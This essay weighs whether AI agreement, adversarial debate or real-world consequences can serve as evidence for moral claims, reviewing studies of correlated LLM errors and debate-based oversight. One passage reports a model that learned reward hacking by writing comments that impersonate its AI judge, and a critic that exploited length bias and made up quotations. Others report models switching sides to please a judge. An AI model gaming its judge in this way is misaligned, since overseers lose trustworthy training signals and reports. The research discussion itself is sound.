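Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how correlated AI agents' errors were in a simulated market where the agents bet on answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong option. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right on 67.6% of questions, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. Forty copies did no better either. The correlation between models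 from four different families was 0.40, a level at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Questions about popular misconceptions may exaggerate the problem, because all the models were trained on text containing the same misconceptions.

Stronger models from different companies are not much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two answers was better. On one dataset, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

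The cause of the correlated errors is uncertain. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain and colleagues trained small models with a different method and saw a slight fall, from 0.17 to 0.15, so preference training is probably not the whole explanation.

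The effective number also leaves out how the errors are spread across questions. For example, eleven reasoners might all repeat one source on 70% of questions and judge independently on the rest, with the source and each reasoner right 60% of the time. Their error correlation would be 0.7. A vote of 8 to 3 can come only from independent judgment, so if the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, the majority's answer is 88% likely to be correct. A vote of 11 to 0 almost always comes from the shared source, so the answer is 60% likely to be correct. If all eleven had always judged independently, a unanimous answer would be 99% likely to be correct.

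### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests can show whether models that miss a question choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with one third if their errors were random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

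*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

Agreement can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can pick out correct answers better than models trained to check each step of an argument, as long as the models' errors are fairly independent. This works best when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers are then less likely to match. If two independent reasoners are each right 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong options, a shared answer is 95% likely to be correct. On a yes-or-no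 question, the format of most tests of moral judgment, the figure is only 69%, because two reasoners who are both wrong must give the same answer.

Forecasts seem to show even stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5, all now old, about 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison probably makes the models look too alike, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

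Spiro also compared the models' errors with errors people had made before ChatGPT existed. Across five topics, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87. Five topics is a very small sample, but the result fits the suspicion that models learned some of their biases from people. A model's agreement with its human readers may therefore not be independent confirmation either.

### The choice of baseline

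To say that models agree too much, we need a baseline for how much they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the answer depends strongly on which baseline we choose. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. But both are wrong on 13%, an error correlation of 0.19, even though neither model's success on a given question affects the other's.

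When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from how the models perform. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, a question that misled all of them looked hard, so the models appeared independent. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity among OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

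This is a good objection to claims that models are alike in some absolute sense, but it does less to restore agreement as evidence. The chance that a majority is right depends on how often its members are wrong together, whether because they share a bias or because the question is hard for everyone. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models' performance, left the correlation between frontier models almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

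### How far models agree about morality

On short moral cases, Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models agreed with one another 91% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with the majority of human annotators. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. On the other 21, many of which philosophers also dispute, the models agreed more after extended reasoning. Some of that increase is expected by chance, because the researchers selected those 21 scenarios for the models' initial disagreement.

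Uncommon verdicts also seem less stable than common ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded Reddit quarrels and found that when at least one model changed its verdict, agreement among the models rose by 1.8 percentage points on average. Models apparently joined the majority more often than they left it. The effect is small, and it would look the same whether the majority was right or merely gave the most familiar answer.

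Moral agreement among models is harder to interpret when they differ from people in the same way. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in earlier research. Each scene either breaks an ordinary social norm or belongs to one of the categories of *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

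The companies' models weighted these foundations differently, but at nearly every company the larger, more capable models were further from the public than the smaller ones. They mostly moved in the same direction, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. If we treat the companies as independent, this could look like several groups converging on a moral insight as their models grew more intelligent. Kirgis suggests that part of the shift comes from training, because loyalty often conflicts with honesty and developers train their models directly to be honest. The ratings alone don't show whether the shift reflects a discovery or a training target that the companies share.

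A single model's verdicts can also conflict with one another. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions to 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and the verdicts varied considerably with the language. On questions that native speakers of each language had already judged, the models scored 0.75 for agreement with those judgments in English and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement.

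The reasoning varied less. Farid and colleagues analyzed the explanations from the best-performing model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and found that utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty led. Because all the explanations came from one network, this pattern doesn't establish that five cultures converged on utilitarianism. In a separate analysis, the team traced more than 26,000 responses to training text. Only about 3% of the wording matched that text verbatim, and the sources differed considerably by language. Similar reasoning can therefore emerge from different texts, which is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes that convergence is evidence of moral insight. Training a separate model on each language's texts would better test whether the reasoning converges.

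### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

All the error correlations above depend on an answer key. On disputed moral questions a tester can observe how often two models agree, but not how often either is wrong. If each is right with probability *p* on yes-or-no questions and their errors have correlation *r*, they agree at a rate of

A = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

Suppose two models agree on 91% of questions, about the rate that Machidon and colleagues found. That one number can't determine two unknown ones, and every row of the next table fits it.

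| Each model is right | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.79 |

The two models could be excellent and nearly independent, or wrong most of the time for the same reasons.

Using human judgments as the answer key doesn't help. If two models share a moral insight that people lack, the tester will mark both wrong on the same question and count the insight as evidence of a shared bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. In ethics, these would have to be settled questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, and models that err independently on those may still err together on disputed ones.

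Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a partial way around the problem. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. The saving is larger when the two texts share more patterns. They removed the part of this measure that came only from which characters the models used, then tested whether the remainder predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

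Pairs of models separated by a greater compression distance tended to share fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After controlling for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. Pairs in the most distant group shared about half as many failures above chance as pairs in the closest group. Compression distance can be measured without an answer key, so a tester could use it to choose a varied panel of models for moral questions. But showing that it predicts shared failure required answer keys, and none of the benchmarks was about ethics.

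### Making agreement more informative

How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how likely the reasoners would have been to agree if the claim were wrong. Testers can lower that likelihood without knowing the answer, mainly by removing shared influences that could lead the reasoners to the same mistake.

Developers could train two models on the writings of two societies that had little contact, after removing from both collections everything about how people ought to treat animals. If both models concluded that confining pigs for life is wrong, neither would be repeating an argument from its training data. Agreement between today's models on the same question shows much less, since all of them were trained on the arguments of animal-rights philosophers. Training separate models would be expensive, and the smaller collections of text might produce weaker reasoners.

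Agreement is also stronger evidence when the models start from different values, especially if the conclusion goes against a model's own starting values. A model trained to favor loyalty and a model trained to favor fairness might both conclude that an employee should report his firm's fraud. The first model's conclusion is stronger evidence because it goes against the model's training, much as Lee Sedol's resignation was good evidence that he had lost because he had been trying to win.

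Simpler methods give smaller gains. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the ten were worth about 2.1 independent reasoners instead of 1.6. Combining weak and strong models had a larger effect in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones doubled the figure to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models, 91.5% against 93.3%, so more independence doesn't always make up for less ability.

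Such precautions would not remove every common cause of agreement. People with the same evolved emotions wrote all the training text, and if those emotions distort moral judgment, models trained on text from separate societies will inherit the same distortion. A realist has to worry about this, but a constructivist who defines correctness by what creatures like us would accept after reflection would not consider a shared human starting point a distortion. On that view, agreement from varied starting values is close to what makes a claim correct.

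### What agreement lacks that a win has

A vote gives a definite count, and AI systems can easily cast thousands of votes. Over many games of Go, luck averages out because the luck in one game is independent of the luck in the next. But if copies of one model share a moral error, even ten thousand votes from them won't average it out.

The count is also easy to manipulate. A developer can add more copies of a favorable model, leave out models that disagree, or train several models toward the same conclusion and count them as independent. Publishing the list of models before the vote would prevent the first two, but not the third.

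Agreement does not depend on the opinions of any particular group of experts, so it could in principle support a claim that ethicists reject. If ten separately trained models reached the same unpopular conclusion, ethicists would have a reason to reconsider it. But they could also reply that all ten share a mistake, and nobody could measure the correlation between the models' errors to check. Commentators who doubted move 37 could have said the same about ten programs that all recommended it. They couldn't dismiss AlphaGo's win that way, and the win didn't depend on any other program agreeing with the move.

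## Surviving an adversarial debate

Reasoners who agree may all have overlooked the same objection. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so at least one system has a reason to look for that objection. Debate also resembles Go more than the other signals do, because it has players, turns and a winner.

### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they can't check. In this zero-sum game, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself.

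"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether this last point is right, rather than weigh everything about both places, because a debater with a better reply would have used it.

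The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a debater lies about how many prime numbers are below a million. Her opponent makes her split the total into a count for each half of the range. At least one of those counts must also be false, so he picks a false one and makes her split it again. After about 20 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks could in theory settle extremely complex questions, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

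In another small test, an image classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't alter them.

### Who picks the winner

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero's training as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Two players who disagree about a move can play on until the game ends, and even a novice can count the score. The dispute about primes also ends in a check that doesn't depend on the judge's opinions.

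A moral debate can instead end in a disagreement over premises. Suppose two systems debate whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a 30-year-old or to a 70-year-old who arrived first. If they disagree about which patient is more likely to survive, medical records can help. But they may agree on all the facts, while one holds that the hospital should save as many years of life as possible and the other holds that every patient has an equal claim. There may then be no smaller step for the judge to check, so she can only choose the premise that seems more plausible to her, and the system that defended it wins.

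*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes a related distinction. When debaters disagree about the solution to a set of equations, it is easy to tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. It is much harder to tell who has won a debate about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial.

Irving and colleagues admitted that a person could easily trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works "for complex moral questions". They asked whether arguments could move judges away from mistaken moral views, and worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. This bias would make judges especially likely to reject arguments for moral insights, which people by definition don't yet accept.

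### Debates where researchers know the answer

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. In most experiments, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. If judges are no more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the opponent has added nothing.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical of them, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played both debaters or the consultant. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges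 to start with a false belief about the topic.

| What people judged | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known developments | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped both mainstream and skeptical judges in the COVID-19 study. Consultancy was risky because nobody contradicted a consultant who was wrong. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge was still right at the end of only 49.3% of those sessions.

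The 16-point gain in the other study probably overstates what debate did. Each question had two options, so judges who started at 41.3% would have risen to 50% if they had ignored their beliefs and guessed. The improvement beyond that is about eight points.

AI judges had mixed results with the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate seemed to entrench the belief, and the model's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. These mixed results are a serious problem because testing thousands of moral claims by debate would be practical only with AI judges.

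Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, so that the verdict could serve as a reward in training. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic made the verdicts more accurate than consultancy did, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs is a small sample, but if the explanation is right, it is a problem for using debate in ethics, where nobody can establish that the critic recognizes correct moral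 claims better than the judge does.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a very short form of debate. They gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them consult an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when people most need help, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Participants were right 71% of the time and the model alone 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

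### Debating 145 questions without an answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried debate on questions where nobody knows the correct answer. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some contentious ones, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times, and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

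Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. If a model put duty before revenge, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own beliefs when they had no description of the judge. A moral position chosen this way reflects the audience the system expects.

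The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to be objective. Every pair of models debated every question, with each model taking three turns of about 200 words. In one format, the debaters wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. In the other, the debaters alternated, and the judge favored whoever spoke second, even though speaking order has no bearing on who is right. This bias was larger than chance could explain in five of the six pairings of models.

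Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with a version of Elo, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed than when they argued against it. The researchers take this as support for the assumption that lies, meaning positions the debater doesn't believe, are harder to defend.

There is another explanation. The same answer won about 85% of the time, no matter which models debated or which one defended it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs were largely responsible, but they didn't measure those beliefs. The judge and the debaters probably had similar training. If they usually agreed, the side the debaters believed would win more often even if sincerity didn't improve their arguments. The winning answers may also have had stronger arguments in their favor, and the experiment can't separate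 these possibilities.

Another result makes the sincerity explanation harder to accept. GPT-5 compared the arguments each model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. For all four models, it rated the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they aren't sure this carries over to AI. Yet the side with the better-rated arguments often didn't win the debate.

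Even if sincerity helps a debater win, it isn't the same as being right. A debater that sincerely believes animals' suffering doesn't matter would have the same advantage defending that belief.

### What a win is worth

A debate win shows that a particular judge preferred one side after hearing particular arguments. As with agreement, how strongly a win supports a claim depends on how likely the claim would have been to win if it were wrong.

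Suppose a claim goes against what the judge believes, and she would side with it in 20% of debates if it were correct and in 10% if it weren't. A win then doubles the odds that the claim is correct, raising a 10% chance to 18%. A loss lowers the 10% only to 9%, because she would probably have rejected the claim either way. When the judge already likes a claim, losses are more informative than wins.

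A win against the judge's own inclinations could therefore be evidence for a moral insight. But the 20% and 10% are invented, and nobody can measure the actual rates without an answer key. If a skilled debater can win 20% of the time with either kind, its wins aren't evidence of insight.

### Whether models give way to the right challenges

Persuasion would be less of a worry if models yielded more to good challenges than to bad ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models by telling them that experts or most people favored a particular answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models corrected a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when nudged toward the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8% of the time when nudged toward a wrong one. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Averaged over the models, the ratio of helpful to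 harmful changes was 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality. Asking the models to reason first raised both rates on moral questions to about 51%, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions lowered both to about 17%.

The moral result is weaker evidence than it seems. An answer counted as "right" if it matched a benchmark's label, and Kim and Flanigan don't treat those labels as moral truth. Before any nudge, the models matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. Models that can't tell which answer the benchmark counts as right are unlikely to favor nudges toward it, so a ratio near 1 is unsurprising. The low starting accuracy is also strange, since GPT-4 had matched crowdworkers' labels far more often in the Delphi study. The way the benchmark was converted into two-option questions may partly explain it.

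Still, a bare appeal to authority or the majority reversed more than a third of the moral answers on average. If a model abandons a moral claim under that kind of pressure, people learn little about the claim. And if such a model judged a debate, a debater could win it over by inventing a consensus.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even an honest and capable debater can lose to a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments in which only one step is wrong but neither side can feasibly work out which. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, split the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and claim that no range contains a divisor. Her opponent knows that she is wrong somewhere, but finding the false step would mean finding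 a divisor, which could take far too long.

In the proposed repair, the opponent gives a probability for each step instead of naming the false one. If he knows that one of the thousand steps is wrong but can't tell which, he can give each a 99.9% chance of being right. The dishonest debater can then gain only by showing that one of his estimates is wrong, but she doesn't know which step is false either.

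Ethics has arguments that look similar. Most people think a year of torture for one person is worse than a mild headache for any number of people. But suppose it is always worse for a thousand times as many people to suffer a slightly milder pain. Enough of these steps lead from the torture to an enormous number of mild headaches that are worse in total. Each step sounds reasonable, and philosophers disagree about whether one of them is false or the conclusion should be accepted. In the prime-number case, the quick test proves that there is a mistake. Here the only sign of a mistake is that people dislike the conclusion, and they would dislike a moral insight too.

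### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

Training gives a debater many chances to learn what fools a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to track accuracy. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

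Adding a critic, which won when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge reliable for longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But the critic exploited the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased toward long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic regularly made up quotations.

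Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. They had the correct answers to their own questions, so they could see when the judge failed. Without such answers, researchers who trained a model to debate ethics would see the reward go up but have no way of knowing whether the model's moral judgment was getting worse.

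Another defense is to use several judges, who may not all have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues (2026) combined people's votes after a debate, weighting each by the person's confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges were less reliable. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models with different personas reversed the pattern, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. A moral insight will nearly always start out as a minority view, so a panel whose members share the same errors is a poor test of one.

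Judges can also avoid a firm verdict by reporting low confidence when a debate has taught them little. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could do this because they stated probabilities. This limits the harm from confusing debates if the judges can tell when they are confused. People who judged the COVID-19 debates were overconfident, though less so than those who had heard only a consultant.

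*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes much of the incentive to persuade. Two AI experts look together for the *crux*, the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may adopt the other's answer. On difficult academic questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method assumes that the experts are honest. In ethics, it could still help people see exactly what they disagree about, but when the crux is whether years of life matter more than equal claims, finding it doesn't settle who is right.

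### Surviving many objections

A defender of debate can reply that philosophers and courts have never had an answer key either. John Stuart Mill argued that people have most reason to trust the beliefs they have invited the whole world to disprove. A single debate doesn't prove much, but when a claim withstands a series of serious objections, that gives people some reason to trust it.

The reply is sound if objections are more dangerous to wrong claims than to right ones. Let *a* be the chance that an objection defeats a correct claim, perhaps by misleading the judge, and *b* the chance that it defeats an incorrect one. Surviving *n* independent objections multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by

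((1 − a) / (1 − b))ⁿ.

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, surviving ten objections multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by about 3.2, which raises a 10% chance to 27%. Ten versions of the same objection count roughly as one, so surviving them raises it only to 11%. If the critics have the same blind spot as the claim's defenders, *b* may be no higher than *a*, and then surviving even a thousand objections would be no evidence for the claim.

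Courts support the reply less than they seem to. Most trials are about what happened, and later evidence can show that a verdict was wrong, as DNA tests have for people convicted by juries. Lawyers can learn from such cases when trials can go wrong, but no later test shows that a judge rejected the better moral argument.

Philosophy is a closer comparison, and a harder test than a short debate. No judge ends the discussion, and critics with very different starting points can keep looking for flaws for generations. This process eliminates weak arguments, but a wrong theory can survive it. Kantianism and utilitarianism have each survived about two centuries of determined criticism, and at least one of them is wrong, because they contradict each other about whether it is ever right to sacrifice one person to save several.

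Some objections are useful no matter who wins the debate. If an opponent points out that a moral claim depends on a false statistic or contradicts something the system said earlier, anyone can check the objection. People can then correct or discard the claim without trusting the judge's verdict on the rest of the debate.

### Debate and the five properties

Debate produces a definite verdict whenever the judge has to choose, though in the 145-question experiment the verdict could depend on who spoke last. Debate also isn't independent of opinion, because the verdict on a question of value is the judge's opinion.

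AI systems can hold thousands of debates quickly, but human judges took about 11 minutes per session in the COVID-19 study. Repeating a debate averages out the effect of lucky phrasing, but not the effect of the judge's existing beliefs. If a judge usually picks the same side, a hundred debates will mostly measure what that judge already thinks.

A debate can vindicate a claim that the judge rejected at first. In experiments with known answers, people sometimes change their minds toward the correct answer. But a debater, unlike AlphaGo, wins only by persuading someone, so a skeptic can always say the judge fell for a clever argument.

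Eloquence can decide a debate, which makes the test easy to game. An equally skilled opponent gives some protection by exposing tricks, as long as the judge understands what has been exposed and doesn't fall for the opponent's tricks instead. A constructivist might give a win more weight, but she would still have to show that the judge was close to ideal, which is hard to do if the judge tends to favor whoever speaks last.

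## Judging a moral claim by what follows when people act on it

When people act on a moral claim, the effects on things like income and health don't depend on how well anyone argued for it, whereas a debater only has to persuade the judge. Practical consequences therefore seem to be the signal closest to a win, though philosophers disagree about whether any observation can count for or against a moral claim.

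### Whether moral claims face observation

In 1977 Gilbert Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks, "That's wrong." To explain the physicist's thought, we have to assume that a proton passed through the chamber, but to explain the onlooker's, we need only assume a belief that cruelty to animals is wrong. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) summarizes the argument, moral facts don't explain anything, so observations give no evidence of them.

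Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. His test, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is to suppose a moral assumption is false and ask whether the same things would still have happened. If Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the Holocaust. If slavery had been less bad, the American movement against it would have grown more slowly. And if the hoodlums had been doing nothing wrong, perhaps because they were cremating a dead pet, the onlooker wouldn't have condemned them.

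Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, points out that such explanations also work without the moral fact. People came to *regard* slavery as more and more oppressive, which explains the movement's growth whether or not they were right. Sturgeon thought this kind of substitution would threaten explanations in microphysics too. Even if he was right, this helps a tester little, because Sturgeon assumed for the sake of argument that there are moral facts. A tester can't start from that assumption when using the movement's growth as evidence that slavery was wrong.

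Barber's own argument is that scientific findings can count against moral convictions, but not the other way around. Suppose marine biologists find that fishing causes fish extreme pain. People who think that eating fish is permissible and that causing unnecessary pain is wrong could change their minds about eating fish or look for flaws in the biologists' methods. But they can't reasonably cite the permissibility of eating fish as evidence that fish feel no pain.

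Anti-realists can explain this easily, since they don't think moral convictions are trustworthy evidence of objective facts. Barber, who leans toward realism, offers another explanation. A man who wants pizza plans a trip to town, then dimly remembers hearing that the pizzeria has closed. He can't argue that it must be open because the trip is a good idea, since the trip is a good idea only if the pizzeria is open. In the same way, the belief that eating fish is permissible rested on the assumption that it doesn't cause great pain.

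On this account, moral judgments are either derived or basic. Derived judgments, like the one about eating fish, depend partly on facts, so new facts can overturn them. Basic judgments, such as that pain is bad, get no support from facts about the world. If Barber is right, we can use consequences to test an AI system's claim that a city should close a prison, but not its claim that future people matter as much as people alive today.

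### Experiments in living

Other philosophers have thought that experience can test basic values too. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to try unusual ways of life, partly because everyone can learn from how they turn out. His own childhood was something like an experiment, since his father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realized that he wouldn't, and became depressed. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson interprets this episode as evidence against Bentham's account of a good life.

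The American pragmatist John Dewey treated all value judgments as hypotheses. Fuerstein explains in *Democratic Experiments* that, for Dewey, such a judgment predicts that living by a value will relieve some dissatisfaction with how people live now. The prediction must hold when people know what the value involves, what it takes to achieve it, and how it affects other things they care about. The judgment becomes settled when many different people confirm it over time.

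In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher described ethics as a social technology that people developed to deal with failures of altruism, and he judged moral changes by how well they serve this purpose. Critics accused him of a "naturalistic fallacy", roughly the mistake of inferring what is good from facts alone, and he replied in *Afterthoughts* (2012). A caste system might keep the peace very effectively, so someone still has to decide whether keeping the peace is enough.

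### What emancipation showed

Anderson's main example is the abolition of slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then experimented with free labor. Fuerstein summarizes the lessons Anderson thinks people learned from British emancipation. Before it, many had assumed that freed people would work only enough to survive unless forced to do more, and that economic progress would suffer. Emancipation showed that pay alone could motivate enough work. As industry grew, prosperity also came to depend much less on the kind of farm labor enslaved people had done.

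This evidence refuted a prediction and undermined the racist belief behind it, that Black people were naturally lazy and wanted nothing beyond subsistence. It did not directly refute the claim that people may own other people. A slaveholder who relied only on his supposed property rights had made no prediction that could fail. Fuerstein accepts that slavery's economic inferiority doesn't entail its moral inferiority. Likewise, a collapse in production would not have shown that slavery was right.

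Even the economic result of emancipation in the United States depends on which costs we count. Output fell, but if we include the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people, total costs fell by much more, and emancipation produced a large economic gain. A planter could have accepted the same production figures, left out those costs, and called emancipation a failure. Whether those costs should count was much of the moral dispute.

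Anderson therefore cares about who gets to interpret an experiment. She argues that by contesting the terms of their work, freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have won them, and partly corrected racist views of them.

### One policy in four steps

Suppose an AI system claims that courts should not jail people for unpaid fines. Testing this by its consequences takes four steps.

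1. The moral claim is that jailing people for unpaid fines is wrong.
2. The factual prediction is that if courts stop doing it, more of these people will have jobs a year later.
3. Researchers measure employment and the amount of money that courts collect.
4. Someone judges whether the result is better.

The prediction doesn't follow from the moral claim alone. The prediction is relevant if the system's reason is that jail does more harm than good. But if the reason is that nobody should lose their freedom for being poor, the claim could be correct even if the policy had no effect on employment.

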